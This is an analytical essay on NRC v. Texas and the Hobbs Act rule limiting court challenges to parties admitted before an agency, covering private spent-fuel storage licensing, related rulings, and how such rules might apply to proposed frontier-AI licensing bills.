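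That sounds closer to ordinary review than to *Kyne*, but the two appeals courts were answering different questions. Immunity concerns whether a court may hear the case, and the D.C. Circuit's test concerns what the plaintiff must then show. The Tenth Circuit also did not hold that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged an ultra vires claim, according to Harvard EELP, an environmental law program. On July 13, Trump revoked both monuments, according to Turtle Talk's *President Trump Revokes Bears Ears and Grand Staircase-Escalante National Monuments* (2026). That gave the plaintiffs most of what they wanted, so the district court may never need to decide the issue.

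Plaintiffs have kept bringing these claims even though they are unlikely to succeed. A tracker cited in Just Security's *Challenging Toxic Air Exemptions* (2026) listed 176 cases with ultra vires claims as of the end of July 2026. According to the article, such claims led to court rulings against a privately funded White House ballroom, the deployment of the National Guard to Chicago and a $100,000 fee for skilled-worker visas. The article was written by a lawyer at the Natural Resources Defense Council, which is bringing its own ultra vires claims, so it naturally emphasizes successes.

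The test is likely to be hardest to apply in suits like the group's own. In 2025 Trump exempted more than 180 industrial facilities from limits on toxic air pollution. The Clean Air Act allows an exemption if the president "determines" that the technology to comply is not available and that the exemption is in the interest of national security. The group argues that some of the exempted plants already met the limits. The Justice Department answers that courts cannot review the basis for the president's determination. Congress set conditions here, as it did in *Kyne*, but the engineers in that case had only to show that nobody had held a vote, while the Clean Air Act leaves the president to judge whether its conditions are met.

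### Disagreeing with an agency after being sued

Two days after the Texas decision, the Supreme Court gave litigants another way around the Hobbs Act in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corp.* (2025). A subsidiary of McKesson, a health care company, had faxed advertisements to medical practices in 2009 and 2010, and a chiropractic office sued on behalf of all the recipients. Federal law bans sending unsolicited advertisements to a "telephone facsimile machine" unless they explain how to opt out, and it lets recipients recover at least $500 for each one.

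During the suit, an uninvolved company asked the FCC whether the law covered faxes that arrive through an online service, and in 2019 the FCC said it did not. The district judge thought the Hobbs Act made that answer binding, because only a court of appeals may "determine the validity" of an FCC order. The judge decertified the class, and the chiropractors were left with $6,000 for 12 faxes.

The Supreme Court reversed by 6 votes to 3. Justice Kavanaugh, who had also written the Texas opinion, held that a district court in an enforcement suit must interpret the statute for itself, while giving the agency's view appropriate respect. He read "determine the validity" of an order to mean issuing a formal judgment that the order is valid or invalid. A judge who merely disagrees with the agency while deciding whether a defendant is liable does not issue such a judgment. Congress can prevent such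 disagreement, as it did in the Clean Water Act by expressly barring review in enforcement cases, but the Hobbs Act has no such clause.

Only Kavanaugh, Roberts and Barrett were in the majority in both *Texas* and *McLaughlin*. In *McLaughlin*, Kavanaugh relied on the "basic presumption of judicial review," citing *Abbott Laboratories* and *Bowen*, which Gorsuch had cited in his *Texas* dissent and the majority there had not discussed. He also thought it unfair to expect everyone whom an FCC order might affect to challenge it within 60 days or lose the right forever. A rancher who misses an NRC notice might make the same objection, but the Hobbs Act allows only a "party" to petition for review and does not address enforcement suits.

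The ruling in *McLaughlin* helped a plaintiff, but it is usually more valuable to a defendant. Suppose the Commission interprets the Atomic Energy Act to require a license for a new kind of equipment, and the government sues a company for using it without one. The company can argue that the Commission misread the Act, even if it never took part in the proceeding and the 60-day deadline passed long ago. A company that has already challenged the interpretation in a court of appeals and lost may not be able to argue the point again, but others can.

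A neighbor who objects to someone else's license rarely gets this chance. The license permits the company to act but requires nothing of the neighbor, so nobody will ever sue the neighbor to enforce it. To raise the issue as a plaintiff, the neighbor would need a right to sue the company for violating a law. The chiropractors had such a right because Congress lets people who receive unlawful faxes sue the sender.

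Days before the Commission issued ISP's license, the Texas legislature banned the storage of spent fuel in the state except at current or former reactor sites. The ban may give Texas an option that Fasken lacks. If ISP built the storage facility, the state could try to enforce the ban and, when ISP pointed to its license, argue under *McLaughlin* that the Commission had no power to grant it. But it is doubtful that *McLaughlin* extends that far, because the Court was dealing with an agency's general interpretation of a statute, and a judge who disregarded ISP's license would come very close to determining its validity. Texas would also have to overcome a 1983 decision in which the Supreme Court treated the regulation of nuclear safety as a federal matter. That decision could defeat the ban even if ISP's license was unlawful.

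## The question of legality that the Court did not decide

The NRC (2024) asked the Supreme Court to take the case and decide both who may sue and whether federal law lets the NRC license private companies to store spent fuel away from the reactors that produced it. The Court ruled for the NRC on who may sue and did not decide the licensing question. Lawyers call this a threshold ruling, which settles whether a court may hear a dispute but not the merits, meaning who is right about the substance.

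The Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit because it should not have heard the case, and the majority wrote that it "need not and does not decide" whether the license was lawful. The decision was sometimes reported as a ruling on that question. For example, Farah (2025), in *Supreme Court upholds license for nuclear fuel storage facility*, wrote that the justices had rejected the Fifth Circuit's view that the Commission had improperly authorized the project.

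### Does the 1954 Act cover spent fuel?

Congress did not mention spent fuel in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Commission derives its power over spent fuel from three provisions about the materials inside it: "special nuclear material" (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), "source material" (mainly natural uranium and thorium) and "byproduct material" (mainly material made radioactive in a reactor). It may license people to possess or use these materials for listed purposes, such as research and medical therapy. Each provision also has a catchall. The one for special nuclear material covers "such other uses as the Commission determines to be appropriate" to carry out the Act.

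In his Supreme Court dissent, Gorsuch objected that spent fuel contains more than these three materials. The Commission wrote in its 1980 regulations that the fuel also includes "other radioactive materials." In 1988 Congress added a definition of spent nuclear fuel to the Act, and one provision now lists the fuel alongside the other three materials, which would be pointless if they already covered it. That is a fair point about drafting, but spent fuel still contains plutonium, and Congress generally forbade private companies to possess plutonium without a license.

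The majority responded to Gorsuch that if the 1954 Act does not cover spent fuel, it does not prohibit anyone from possessing it either, and ISP could have built its storage facility without asking the Commission. ISP would have gained from this reading, but its own lawyer told the justices that it was "not a credible interpretation." Gorsuch replied that in 1982 Congress confined storage to two kinds of place, and that before then a reactor's license covered the fuel kept at the reactor. He did not identify a provision that would have stopped anyone else from storing spent fuel before 1982.

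Gorsuch's argument about the listed purposes avoids this problem. Under it, nobody may possess the materials without a license, but the Commission can grant licenses only for purposes like those on the lists. Courts usually read a catchall in light of the specific items before it. Gorsuch saw the listed uses as productive, whereas a storage facility merely holds the fuel. But the phrase "determines to be appropriate" suggests that Congress left the choice largely to the Commission, and courts still respect that kind of delegation after *Loper Bright*.

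Gorsuch also quoted a 1978 acknowledgment by the Commission's chairman that the Act did "not explicitly authorize the regulation of radioactive waste facilities." The chairman conceded little, because the Commission claims only an implicit power.

The majority thought the Supreme Court had already rejected Gorsuch's reading in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). California had paused construction of new nuclear plants until more storage for spent fuel became available, and the Court held that federal law did not override the pause. The Court noted that the Commission regulated the storage of spent fuel, and treated nuclear waste disposal as a matter for the federal government. But nobody in that case had challenged the Commission's regulations, so Gorsuch was right that the Court had never decided whether they were lawful,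 though it had plainly assumed they were.

### What Congress did in 1982

Gorsuch based his main argument on the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, which provides for interim storage at reactor sites and at federally owned facilities. Section 10155(h) adds that nothing "in this chapter" should be construed to "encourage, authorize, or require" the use of a private storage facility away from a reactor. Gorsuch read these provisions together as a ban on such facilities. He asked why Congress would have named two kinds of place if the Commission could license storage anywhere, and he relied on the rule that a specific statute prevails over a general one.

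The Commission had answered this argument two decades earlier, in the dispute over Private Fuel Storage's planned site in Utah. Utah was a party to that licensing proceeding, but the licensing board refused to consider whether the 1982 Act prohibited the project, because the argument was a challenge to the 1980 regulations. In 2002 Utah asked the commissioners to declare that they had no jurisdiction, and separately petitioned them to amend the regulations. The commissioners refused both requests, and Utah challenged the second refusal in *Bullcreek v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (D.C. Cir. 2004).

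The Commission argued that section 10155(h) contains no prohibition and concerns only the programs created by the 1982 Act. One of these programs let the Department of Energy provide up to 1,900 metric tons of storage, under contracts made before 1990, to utilities that had run out of room at their reactors. The Commission read section 10155(h) as keeping the department from taking over a private facility for this purpose. Its own licensing power came from the 1954 Act, so it did not need the 1982 Act to "authorize" anything. The D.C. Circuit agreed that Congress had not repealed the earlier power.

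This reading also answers Gorsuch's question about the two kinds of place. Congress was encouraging utilities to store fuel at their reactors and offering some federal space if that failed. It also found that the owners of spent fuel had "the primary responsibility" for interim storage. Section 10155(h) only governs how courts read the 1982 Act, although its opening words, "Notwithstanding any other provision of law," sound like an override of the 1954 Act. Committee members had discussed existing private storage away from reactors, so they knew there was something to ban.

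Gorsuch had a better point about *Bullcreek*. The challengers there had conceded that the 1954 Act gave the Commission the power, so the D.C. Circuit had to decide only whether Congress took it away in 1982. The majority cited the case to show both that the 1954 Act granted the power and that the 1982 Act left it in place. The Commission has the better argument about the 1982 Act, but the issue under the 1954 Act is closer, and neither *Pacific Gas* nor *Bullcreek* decided it. The Fifth Circuit decided it against the Commission in *State of Texas v. NRC* (2023), but the Supreme Court reversed that judgment.

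### The "about 10" existing sites

The majority also relied on practice, writing that the Commission had licensed private off-site storage before and after 1980 and that companies now store spent fuel at "about 10" privately owned sites with no active reactor.

Gorsuch went through the list and noted that eight of the sites appeared to be closed nuclear plants that still held fuel. Another was the GE Morris facility in Illinois, which General Electric built to reprocess fuel and which became a storage site by default when reprocessing collapsed. The tenth, Private Fuel Storage, was never built, so it can't be among the sites that now hold fuel.

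GE Morris is therefore the only working example, and it did not begin as a storage business. The Commission first licensed it in 1971 and renewed the license after adopting the 1980 regulations. The majority's phrase "about 50 years of consistent congressional action, agency practice, and judicial interpretation" makes the record sound more extensive than it is. Still, an agency does not lose a power by using it rarely, and Congress has left the regulations in place since 1980.

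### Why the majority discussed the merits anyway

Everything the majority wrote about the Commission's licensing power was dicta, meaning statements not needed for the decision, because the majority had already held that Texas and Fasken could not sue. Dicta do not bind later courts, although lower courts take the Supreme Court's dicta seriously.

The majority explained that it was responding to the dissent and did not want readers to think it was "buying into a premise that the Commission is wrong." Gorsuch called the discussion "a curious choice" for a Court that believed it had no jurisdiction over the issue. That objection did not apply to his own discussion of the merits, since he thought Texas and Fasken were entitled to sue.

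Gorsuch was right about the legal status of the discussion, but the majority had a practical reason for it. Three justices had called the license plainly illegal. If the other six had said nothing, ISP's customers and lenders might have wondered whether those six agreed. The drawback is that the majority endorsed much of the Commission's case without having to answer every argument against it. It never addressed Gorsuch's reading of the catchalls.

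In a July 2025 article for the National Law Review, lawyers at Foley & Lardner called the result a "catch-22" for opponents, who must first find a way into court and may then face justices who have already made up their minds. Pillsbury, which represents Holtec, saw the opinion as a "convincing roadmap" for rejecting future challenges. Lower courts would probably follow its reasoning, but the justices would remain free to depart from it, particularly on the 1954 Act.

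### Two licenses and no storage sites

The Supreme Court's decision restored ISP's license, and the Court soon did the same for Holtec's. The NRC (2023) had licensed Holtec on May 9, 2023 to store about 8,680 metric tons of fuel in 500 canisters in Lea County, New Mexico, for 40 years. Holtec planned to expand to 10,000 canisters in 19 further phases. In March 2024 the Fifth Circuit vacated that license too, following its Texas ruling. The Supreme Court set this judgment aside on June 30, 2025, in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission, et al. v. Fasken Land and Minerals, Ltd* (2025), and sent the case back to the Fifth Circuit.

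By the time the Fifth Circuit dismissed the challenge on October 20, Holtec had abandoned the New Mexico site. A 2023 state law barred storing high-level radioactive waste there without the state's explicit consent. After the Texas decision, Holtec still expected to move forward, and Governor Michelle Lujan Grisham remained committed to stopping the project (ANS's *Holtec pulls out of New Mexico SNF interim storage project*, 2025). But Holtec soon told its local partners that the law and the state's opposition had made the project "impossible in the near future" (quoted in Beyond Nuclear's *Is Holtec pulling out of New Mexico?*). It then canceled its agreement with them, citing an "untenable path forward," and said it would work with other states willing to store fuel (World Nuclear News' *Holtec cancels plans for New Mexico interim storage facility*).

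ISP gave up its immediate plans even sooner. After its victory, it said it would not continue without Texas's consent, according to the Texas Tribune's *Supreme Court clears the way for temporary nuclear waste storage in Texas* (2025). As of early December 2026, there was no sign that Texas had consented.

Both states had also passed laws to deny the facilities other environmental permits. Federal law might override these laws, but each company chose not to build over the state's objection. Although Texas lost in the Supreme Court, it has so far kept the fuel out.

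Holtec's license remains in effect, although the project has no site. In a brief supporting Beyond Nuclear's petition to the Supreme Court, New Mexico, Michigan, and Utah (2025) called it "a license in search of a home." They warned that a future host state would be unable to contest the license's terms, and that a ready license would weaken the state's position in bargaining with Congress. The warning about bargaining is plausible, but the claim about contesting the license goes too far. The Commission licensed a facility in Lea County, so Holtec would need at least an amendment to build elsewhere. Section 189 provides for hearings on amendments and new licenses. A new host state could therefore try to intervene, although the Commission might limit the hearing to what had changed.

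A year later, the Department of Energy chose Utah and two other states to begin drafting host agreements, Patel reported. The department's approach lets a state negotiate before anything is built, whereas ISP and Holtec obtained federal licenses first and then could not win their host states' support.

In the meantime, most spent fuel stays where it is. Larson (2026), in *Nuclear Waste Storage Sites In The United States*, counted 80 storage sites, 26 of them without an operating reactor to bring in revenue. The amount of stored fuel should roughly double by 2048. The federal government has already paid $12.2 billion in judgments.

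### Who could still bring the question to court

A license remains in force until it expires or an agency or court takes it away, even if no court has confirmed the agency's power to issue it. ISP and Holtec can therefore hold valid licenses for decades even if the Supreme Court never decides whether the Commission had that power.

Opponents will get new chances to intervene if the projects resume. ISP would need a license amendment for each of its seven planned expansions, and either company would have to apply for renewal after 40 years. Another company could apply to build a private storage facility. Anyone admitted to one of these proceedings could take the legal question to court, and a petitioner whom the Commission turned away might get a court to decide it by challenging the refusal, as Beyond Nuclear did on its narrower objection.

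Texas does not have to wait for a new application. Like Utah in 2002, it could petition the Commission to amend the 1980 regulations so that they no longer allow private storage away from reactors. The Commission would almost certainly refuse, but Texas would be a party to its own request and could seek review of the refusal in the Fifth Circuit, which *Bullcreek* does not bind. The Supreme Court did not discuss this route, but *Bullcreek* shows that it can lead to a ruling on the merits. A victory would not automatically cancel ISP's license, but it would give Texas a strong basis for asking the Commission to revoke it.

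A ruling for Texas would also revive the conflict between the Fifth and D.C. Circuits, and the Supreme Court often takes cases to resolve such conflicts. The 2025 reversal removed that conflict, so the justices have little reason to return to the issue soon. Congress could settle the issue at any time by stating whether the Commission may license private storage away from reactors.

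## Whether access to court should depend on taking part before the agency

Congress could abolish the rule in *NRC v. Texas* by changing one word of the Hobbs Act, from "party" to "person." The justices interpreted the text and did not consider whether Congress should change it. That policy question is harder, partly because many of the usual arguments for the rule support only a much milder one.

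### Three requirements that people run together

The mildest requirement is issue exhaustion, under which a court will consider only objections that someone has already raised with the agency. It limits which arguments can be made rather than who can sue. In the Holtec case, the court refused to consider one argument from the Sierra Club and its allies because they had raised it with the licensing board but not with the commissioners.

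A participation requirement only slightly limits who can go to court. The challenger must have taken part before the agency in some form, and a written comment may be enough. A requirement of formal admission is far more demanding, because the agency, or a court correcting the agency, must have accepted the challenger as a party.

Congress has used these requirements separately and together. Under the Clean Air Act, a court reviewing certain environmental rules may hear only objections that someone raised "with reasonable specificity" during the comment period, but the challenger need not have been admitted as a party. Under the Natural Gas Act, the challenger must have been a party and must have raised the objection in a request for rehearing.

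Where a statute doesn't address issue exhaustion, courts decide whether to require it. In *Sims v. Apfel* (2000), the Supreme Court declined to require it of people appealing the denial of Social Security benefits. The Court reasoned that the justification for requiring it depends on how closely the agency's process resembles a lawsuit, in which the parties must develop the issues. In a benefits case, the agency's own judge investigates the facts, while an NRC hearing is much more like a lawsuit.

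Texas and Fasken would have fared differently under each requirement:

| Requirement | Texas | Fasken |
|---|---|---|
| Someone raised the issue with the agency | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| The challenger took part in some form | Yes, by commenting | Yes, by commenting and petitioning |
| The agency admitted the challenger as a party | No | No |

The first row is doubtful because, according to the majority, neither challenger had told the Commission that it lacked the power to license private storage away from reactors. They could have answered that raising the point would have been futile, since the commissioners had rejected the same argument from Utah in 2002. Courts sometimes accept that excuse. But even under a more generous statute, the Fifth Circuit might have been barred from considering the argument on which Texas won there.

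### The case for the rule

Supporters of the rule want experts to consider objections before judges do. A licensing board with two technical members is better placed than three appellate judges to decide whether a burning gas well could overheat a cask. An applicant can also correct a mistake more easily before the license issues, as ISP did when it produced the missing lizard studies. But experts also consider objections raised in comments, which the NRC staff answered at length in the final EIS. Issue exhaustion would be enough if the rule's only aim were to let experts go first.

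The rule also gives courts a better record. Appellate judges do not hear witnesses, so they depend on what the agency collected. At an evidentiary hearing, each side submits expert testimony and the board questions the experts. Utah's dispute over aircraft crashes went through this process for years, and a court reviewing the result would have had far more evidence to consider than a comment and the staff's reply. This is the best argument for formal admission, because the agency can't hold an evidentiary hearing with everyone who sends a letter. But it applies only to disputes about facts. Judges can decide legal questions, such as whether the Atomic Energy Act covers private storage, by reading the statute.

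Finality matters to anyone investing in a project. The party requirement adds to the certainty provided by the Hobbs Act's 60-day filing deadline by limiting who may sue. A lender can check the list of intervenors to see who might sue. This certainty is incomplete, though, because petitioners who are denied intervention can challenge their exclusion in court. Beyond Nuclear's challenge to its exclusion from the Holtec proceeding did not end until January 2026, 32 months after the NRC issued the license.

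Another worry is that opponents will hold back their best argument until the applicant has spent its money. The Supreme Court addressed a similar problem in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978). Opponents of a plant in Midland, Michigan, had mentioned energy conservation to the agency in vague terms, then complained in court that the agency had not studied it properly. The Court sided with the agency and wrote that agency proceedings should not be "a game." However, those opponents had joined the proceeding as intervenors, and the problem still arose. Requiring them to state their objection clearly would have prevented it.

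So formal admission is needed for a tested factual record, and it adds something to finality. Congress could get most of the other benefits from issue exhaustion and a short deadline. Congress did roughly this for broadcast licenses, where even a party must ask the FCC to reconsider before raising in court a question the FCC has had no chance to consider.

### The case against it

Critics object that the agency controls who may sue it. The Supreme Court majority replied that this charge "rings hollow" because Texas had never tried to intervene and a court had reviewed Fasken's exclusion. This is a good answer to Texas and Fasken, but it is less reassuring as a general defense of the rule, because courts defer to the Commission when it rejects a contention for lack of factual support.

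The Commission can also change the conditions for joining a proceeding without going to Congress. Its March 2026 proposals, such as requiring organizations to hire attorneys, could have affected who has a right to sue. But the NRC asked for comments on ways to "refine, but not raise" the tests for contentions, and it dropped some of its harsher proposals before issuing the final rule. Courts can also review such rules. A legislature that wants more protection could write the admission test into the statute.

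Admission requires money and expertise. In its March proposal, the NRC assumed that a petitioner spends an average of 1,950 hours on a case under the old rules, at $296 an hour, or about $577,000. That covers the whole case, including any hearing and appeals, so the cost of seeking admission alone should be much lower. The figure is also a rough guess, because the NRC has no data on what petitioners spend and assumed that they put in about half as many hours as the applicant.

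Defenders of the rule can answer that suing is also expensive, and that anyone who claims a nuclear facility is unsafe should have evidence. This answer is fair when the challenger's objection is factual.

The expense is harder to justify for a purely legal objection, which must still go through the board and the commissioners before a court considers it.

People who learn of a harm late have a different complaint. Suppose a rancher bought land beside the Texas site in 2020. The period for petitions to intervene had ended in the fall of 2018. The NRC issued the license in September 2021, and the Hobbs Act allowed suits until that November. The rancher would have owned the land for that whole period but had no right to sue. The exception for late contentions would not have helped, because it requires new information about the project, and a change in who owns the land next door doesn't qualify.

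The party requirement made the effective cutoff about three years earlier, at a time when the NRC had published neither its safety findings nor its draft EIS. Every deadline shuts someone out, and a company can't wait for all its future neighbors before it starts to build, but Congress reduced this problem in the Clean Air Act. Under that law, the Environmental Protection Agency must reconsider a rule if an important objection arose only after the comment period or was impracticable to raise during it, and a court can review a refusal.

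The most serious objection to the rule is that mistakes in an applicant's favor may go uncorrected. The applicant is always a party, so it can sue whenever the Commission wrongly refuses a license. But if no outsider has been admitted to the proceeding, nobody can challenge a wrongly granted license in court. An agency that dislikes losing in court then has a reason to lean toward granting licenses.

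The usual reply is that others also check for safety errors. NRC staff review every application, whether or not anyone objects, and judges defer so much on technical matters that lawsuits might catch few errors anyway. For new reactors, mandatory hearings at the end of the review added another check, but the NRC weakened it in 2026 by moving the hearings to the early stages. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the change would give the public "greater visibility into licensing decisions." *NRC guts mandatory sufficiency hearings for Reactor Licensing Effective June 8, 2026*, by the citizens' group Three Mile Island Alert, complains that the hearing now comes 30 days after the NRC accepts an application, before there is any staff review to check. Earlier hearings may well be more useful to the public, but they can't catch errors in a staff review that hasn't happened yet, so contested hearings now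 matter more.

### How often outsiders get in, and what happens then

Over the past 20 years, according to the NRC, the Commission or its boards granted hearing requests in 60 percent of the proceedings in which someone filed one. That figure counts proceedings rather than petitioners, so it would presumably include the ISP case among those granted, even though the board turned away three of the four groups and never held an evidentiary hearing.

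The odds for a single contention are worse. Most fail, according to Pillsbury's *Comments on Proposed Rule* (2026), although the firm represents applicants and gave no count. Both statements can be true because a petitioner needs only one admissible contention to join the proceeding. Neither covers people who looked at the requirements and never filed.

Opponents concentrated on big projects. They nearly always requested hearings on early site permits and combined licenses (permission to build and run a plant) for large reactors. They often contested license renewals but rarely challenged amendments to reactor licenses. The NRC granted eight combined license applications for large reactors, four of which went to an evidentiary hearing. It did not report how many contentions succeeded after a board heard the evidence, which would be the best measure of whether admitted opponents tend to be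 right.

Hearings have been slow. A ruling on a contention took about three and a half months on average. The Commission's model schedule then allowed about nine months for the evidentiary phase, but actual cases averaged substantially longer. In its announcement of the final rule, carried by Newsroom America, the NRC acknowledged that hearings often took years. Opponents did not cause all of that delay, because some of it came from waiting for the staff's review.

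These figures don't show whether the hearings made anything safer. The law firm Orrick thinks many were a poor use of time. Its *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) complains of long disputes over issues with "limited material impact" on health, safety or the environment, but does not measure how common these were. To test the claim, a researcher could count the design changes and license conditions that came out of hearings and ask engineers how much each reduced the risk. The NRC did nothing like this in its analysis.

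Utah's experience shows why the results would be hard to judge. Utah won on the risk of aircraft crashes, and the applicant prevailed two years later. Those two years could be seen as a delay or as a much more careful study of a real danger. Nobody ever built the storage facility, so there is no operating record.

### Who would save the $51.7 million

The NRC projected that its March 2026 proposal would save $51.7 million from 2026 to 2030. It estimated the hours each group spends on a case, multiplied them by an hourly labor cost, and assumed 15 contested cases a year.

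| Group | Hours per case, old rules | Hours per case, proposal | Saving over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 3,925 | 3,300 | $21.5 million |
| Licensing boards and appeals staff | 4,700 | 3,450 | $14.8 million |
| NRC technical staff and attorneys | 4,150 | 3,050 | $13.0 million |
| Petitioners | 1,950 | 1,650 | $2.7 million |

The NRC then subtracted the $0.3 million cost of writing the final rule. In present value, the total is $46.0 million at a 3 percent discount rate and $39.6 million at 7 percent.

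More than half of the savings would go to the NRC and about 5 percent to petitioners. Petitioners would spend 15 percent fewer hours, but their costs would fall by only about 6 percent because the proposed attorney requirement would raise their average hourly cost from $296 to $328.

These estimates are uncertain. The NRC had limited data on its own staff's hours and none on applicants' spending. It also multiplied one petitioner's hours by the number of cases, although four groups petitioned in the ISP case alone. The estimate of 15 cases a year depends on a forecast of up to nine new reactor applications annually, and the savings would be smaller with fewer cases.

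The NRC's estimate counted only labor. It put no value on a plant starting up sooner, which could be worth far more to an applicant than lower legal bills. It also didn't include the cost of a safety problem that might go unnoticed in a hurried hearing, or the loss to people who can't meet a shorter deadline. The estimate also covers some proposals that the Commission later dropped.

Even if the estimate is right, it has little bearing on who should have access to court. The NRC expected substantial savings from shortening the hearing and the wait between admission and the hearing. Congress could shorten both and still let people sue without having been admitted to the proceeding.

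### What states, industry and environmental groups want

Unusual allies asked the Supreme Court to uphold the Fifth Circuit's decision in the Texas case. They included Beyond Nuclear, Don't Waste Michigan, the Permian Basin Petroleum Association, Senator Ted Cruz and the Pacific Legal Foundation, which litigates for property rights. New Mexico and Michigan filed on the same side as Idaho and a group of seven states led by Utah. The Court could not have upheld the decision without finding some way for Texas or Fasken to sue, so all of these filers wanted courts to be able to hear at least this case. Among the outside groups whose position the Court listed, only Holtec asked it to reverse.

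Comments on the 2026 hearing rule also do not divide neatly between the interests of applicants and petitioners. Pillsbury strongly supported faster hearings, but it opposed separating standing from contentions and requiring applicants to respond with evidence before a contention was admitted, because both changes could delay its clients and raise their expenses. The Commission dropped both changes, which also helped petitioners. Elsewhere, the firm wanted stricter treatment of opponents. It feared that they would file new contentions just before the record closed to cause delay, and it asked the Commission to reject plainly defective petitions without further briefing.

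Two groups that favor advanced reactors took positions in between. The Breakthrough Institute's *NRC Should Streamline Adjudications, not Shift the Burden* backed quicker hearings but warned that the proposal might gain speed by "moving burdens earlier" and "narrowing later access points." It argued that full evidence should come after a contention is admitted, though it supported the attorney requirement for organizations. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance wanted to keep the public's opportunity to raise concerns, with strict admission standards for contentions filed after the record closes.

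State attorneys general have opposed related NRC proposals. The California Attorney General (2026) joined a multistate letter in August against new procedures for environmental reviews, arguing that they would curtail public participation. In November, an Illinois-led coalition opposed a proposal that would remove opportunities to take part when a plant closes (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Trump Administration to Stop Its Rapid*, 2026).

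The dispute over environmental reviews bears on contested hearings, though neither letter concerned them. People without an admissible contention raise objections with the NRC mainly by commenting on a draft EIS. If the agency narrows that opportunity too, strict admission rules become harder to defend on the ground that everyone else can still comment. A statute that replaced formal admission with issue exhaustion would depend even more on the chance to comment, since people can't raise an issue with an agency that has not asked for their views.

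## When the rule would apply to a frontier AI license

As of early December 2026, no federal statute requires a developer to get a license before training or releasing a frontier AI model (one of the most capable models). Companies may need an export license to ship advanced AI chips to some countries, but that license doesn't determine who may build or release a model. So the rule in *NRC v. Texas* has no frontier AI license to apply to yet.

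President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 expressly rejected mandatory licensing, according to the law firm Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). The order gives the government 30 days of access to certain models before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reported that the reviews are voluntary.

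Members of the Congress that begins in January 2027 have shown more interest in regulation. But as Londono (2026) pointed out for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, any bill would have to survive a presidential veto. Bills that the current Congress doesn't pass will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them, but their texts are still the best guide to what a licensing law might contain.

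### Bills that would require testing or approval

In 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a short framework under which an independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models. In 2024, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published a model bill under which a new agency would issue permits. A U.S. Senate bill that year, *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, would have put the office in the Commerce Department.

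Hawley and Blumenthal asked for less in September 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would bar anyone from deploying a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations unless they took part in an Energy Department testing program. On request, developers would also have to hand over materials such as code and model weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Violations would cost at least $1 million a day.

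This is a condition on release, but it isn't quite a license, because the department would not approve or reject anything. A developer whose model did badly on every test could still release it. The bill addresses licensing only as a subject for study, requiring the department to send Congress a plan within 360 days that recommends "licensing requirements," among other things. The senators pressed for a vote in September 2026, but House Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled that the House would not act on AI before the election, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

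A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar comes much closer to what the NRC does. It would ban "superintelligence" and pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Cappelletti (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, that the bill includes prison terms of up to 20 years and is unlikely to pass. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, described the arrangement as, in effect, a permitting process.

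Opponents might want to contest any approval granted under the Sanders–Casar bill. In their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors promise "model review processes" but mention neither hearings for outsiders nor court review. A one-page summary could easily omit both, so their absence is weak evidence about the bill itself.

### Bills that would let the government stop a model

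Other proposals would let developers go ahead unless the government stepped in. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reported that the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September. A House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

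A developer that needs a license has to wait until the agency grants one. If the agency instead has only a power to block releases and does nothing, the developer can release the model, and opponents usually have no order to challenge in court. They could ask a court to make the agency act, but in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) the Supreme Court held that courts should normally presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law.

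The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the most detailed review provisions. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23 with Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The bill would license auditors rather than developers. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire a licensed auditor to assess how well they control catastrophic risks. The auditor could recommend changes but could not stop a release. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

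The Secretary could then issue a provisional emergency order suspending or restricting the model, and the developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of receiving the request, so by day 40 at the latest. The provisional order would lapse by day 45 unless the Secretary replaced it with a final order, which would last 90 days and could be renewed. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one existed, except on constitutional claims. A developer could therefore lose the use of a model for up to 45 days before a judge considered whether the Secretary had good reason.

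The table compares the decisions in the two bills.

| Question | U.S. Senate testing bill | FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | FRONTIER Act, auditor licenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The Energy Department tests but does not approve | The Secretary of Commerce | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Do outsiders get a hearing? | Silent | The hearing is for the developer; silent on outsiders | Silent |
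| Who may sue? | Silent | The bill names no plaintiff | Silent |
| Where? | Silent | The federal district court in Washington, D.C. | Silent |
| By when? | Silent | No deadline to sue; 30 days to appeal the court's judgment | Silent |

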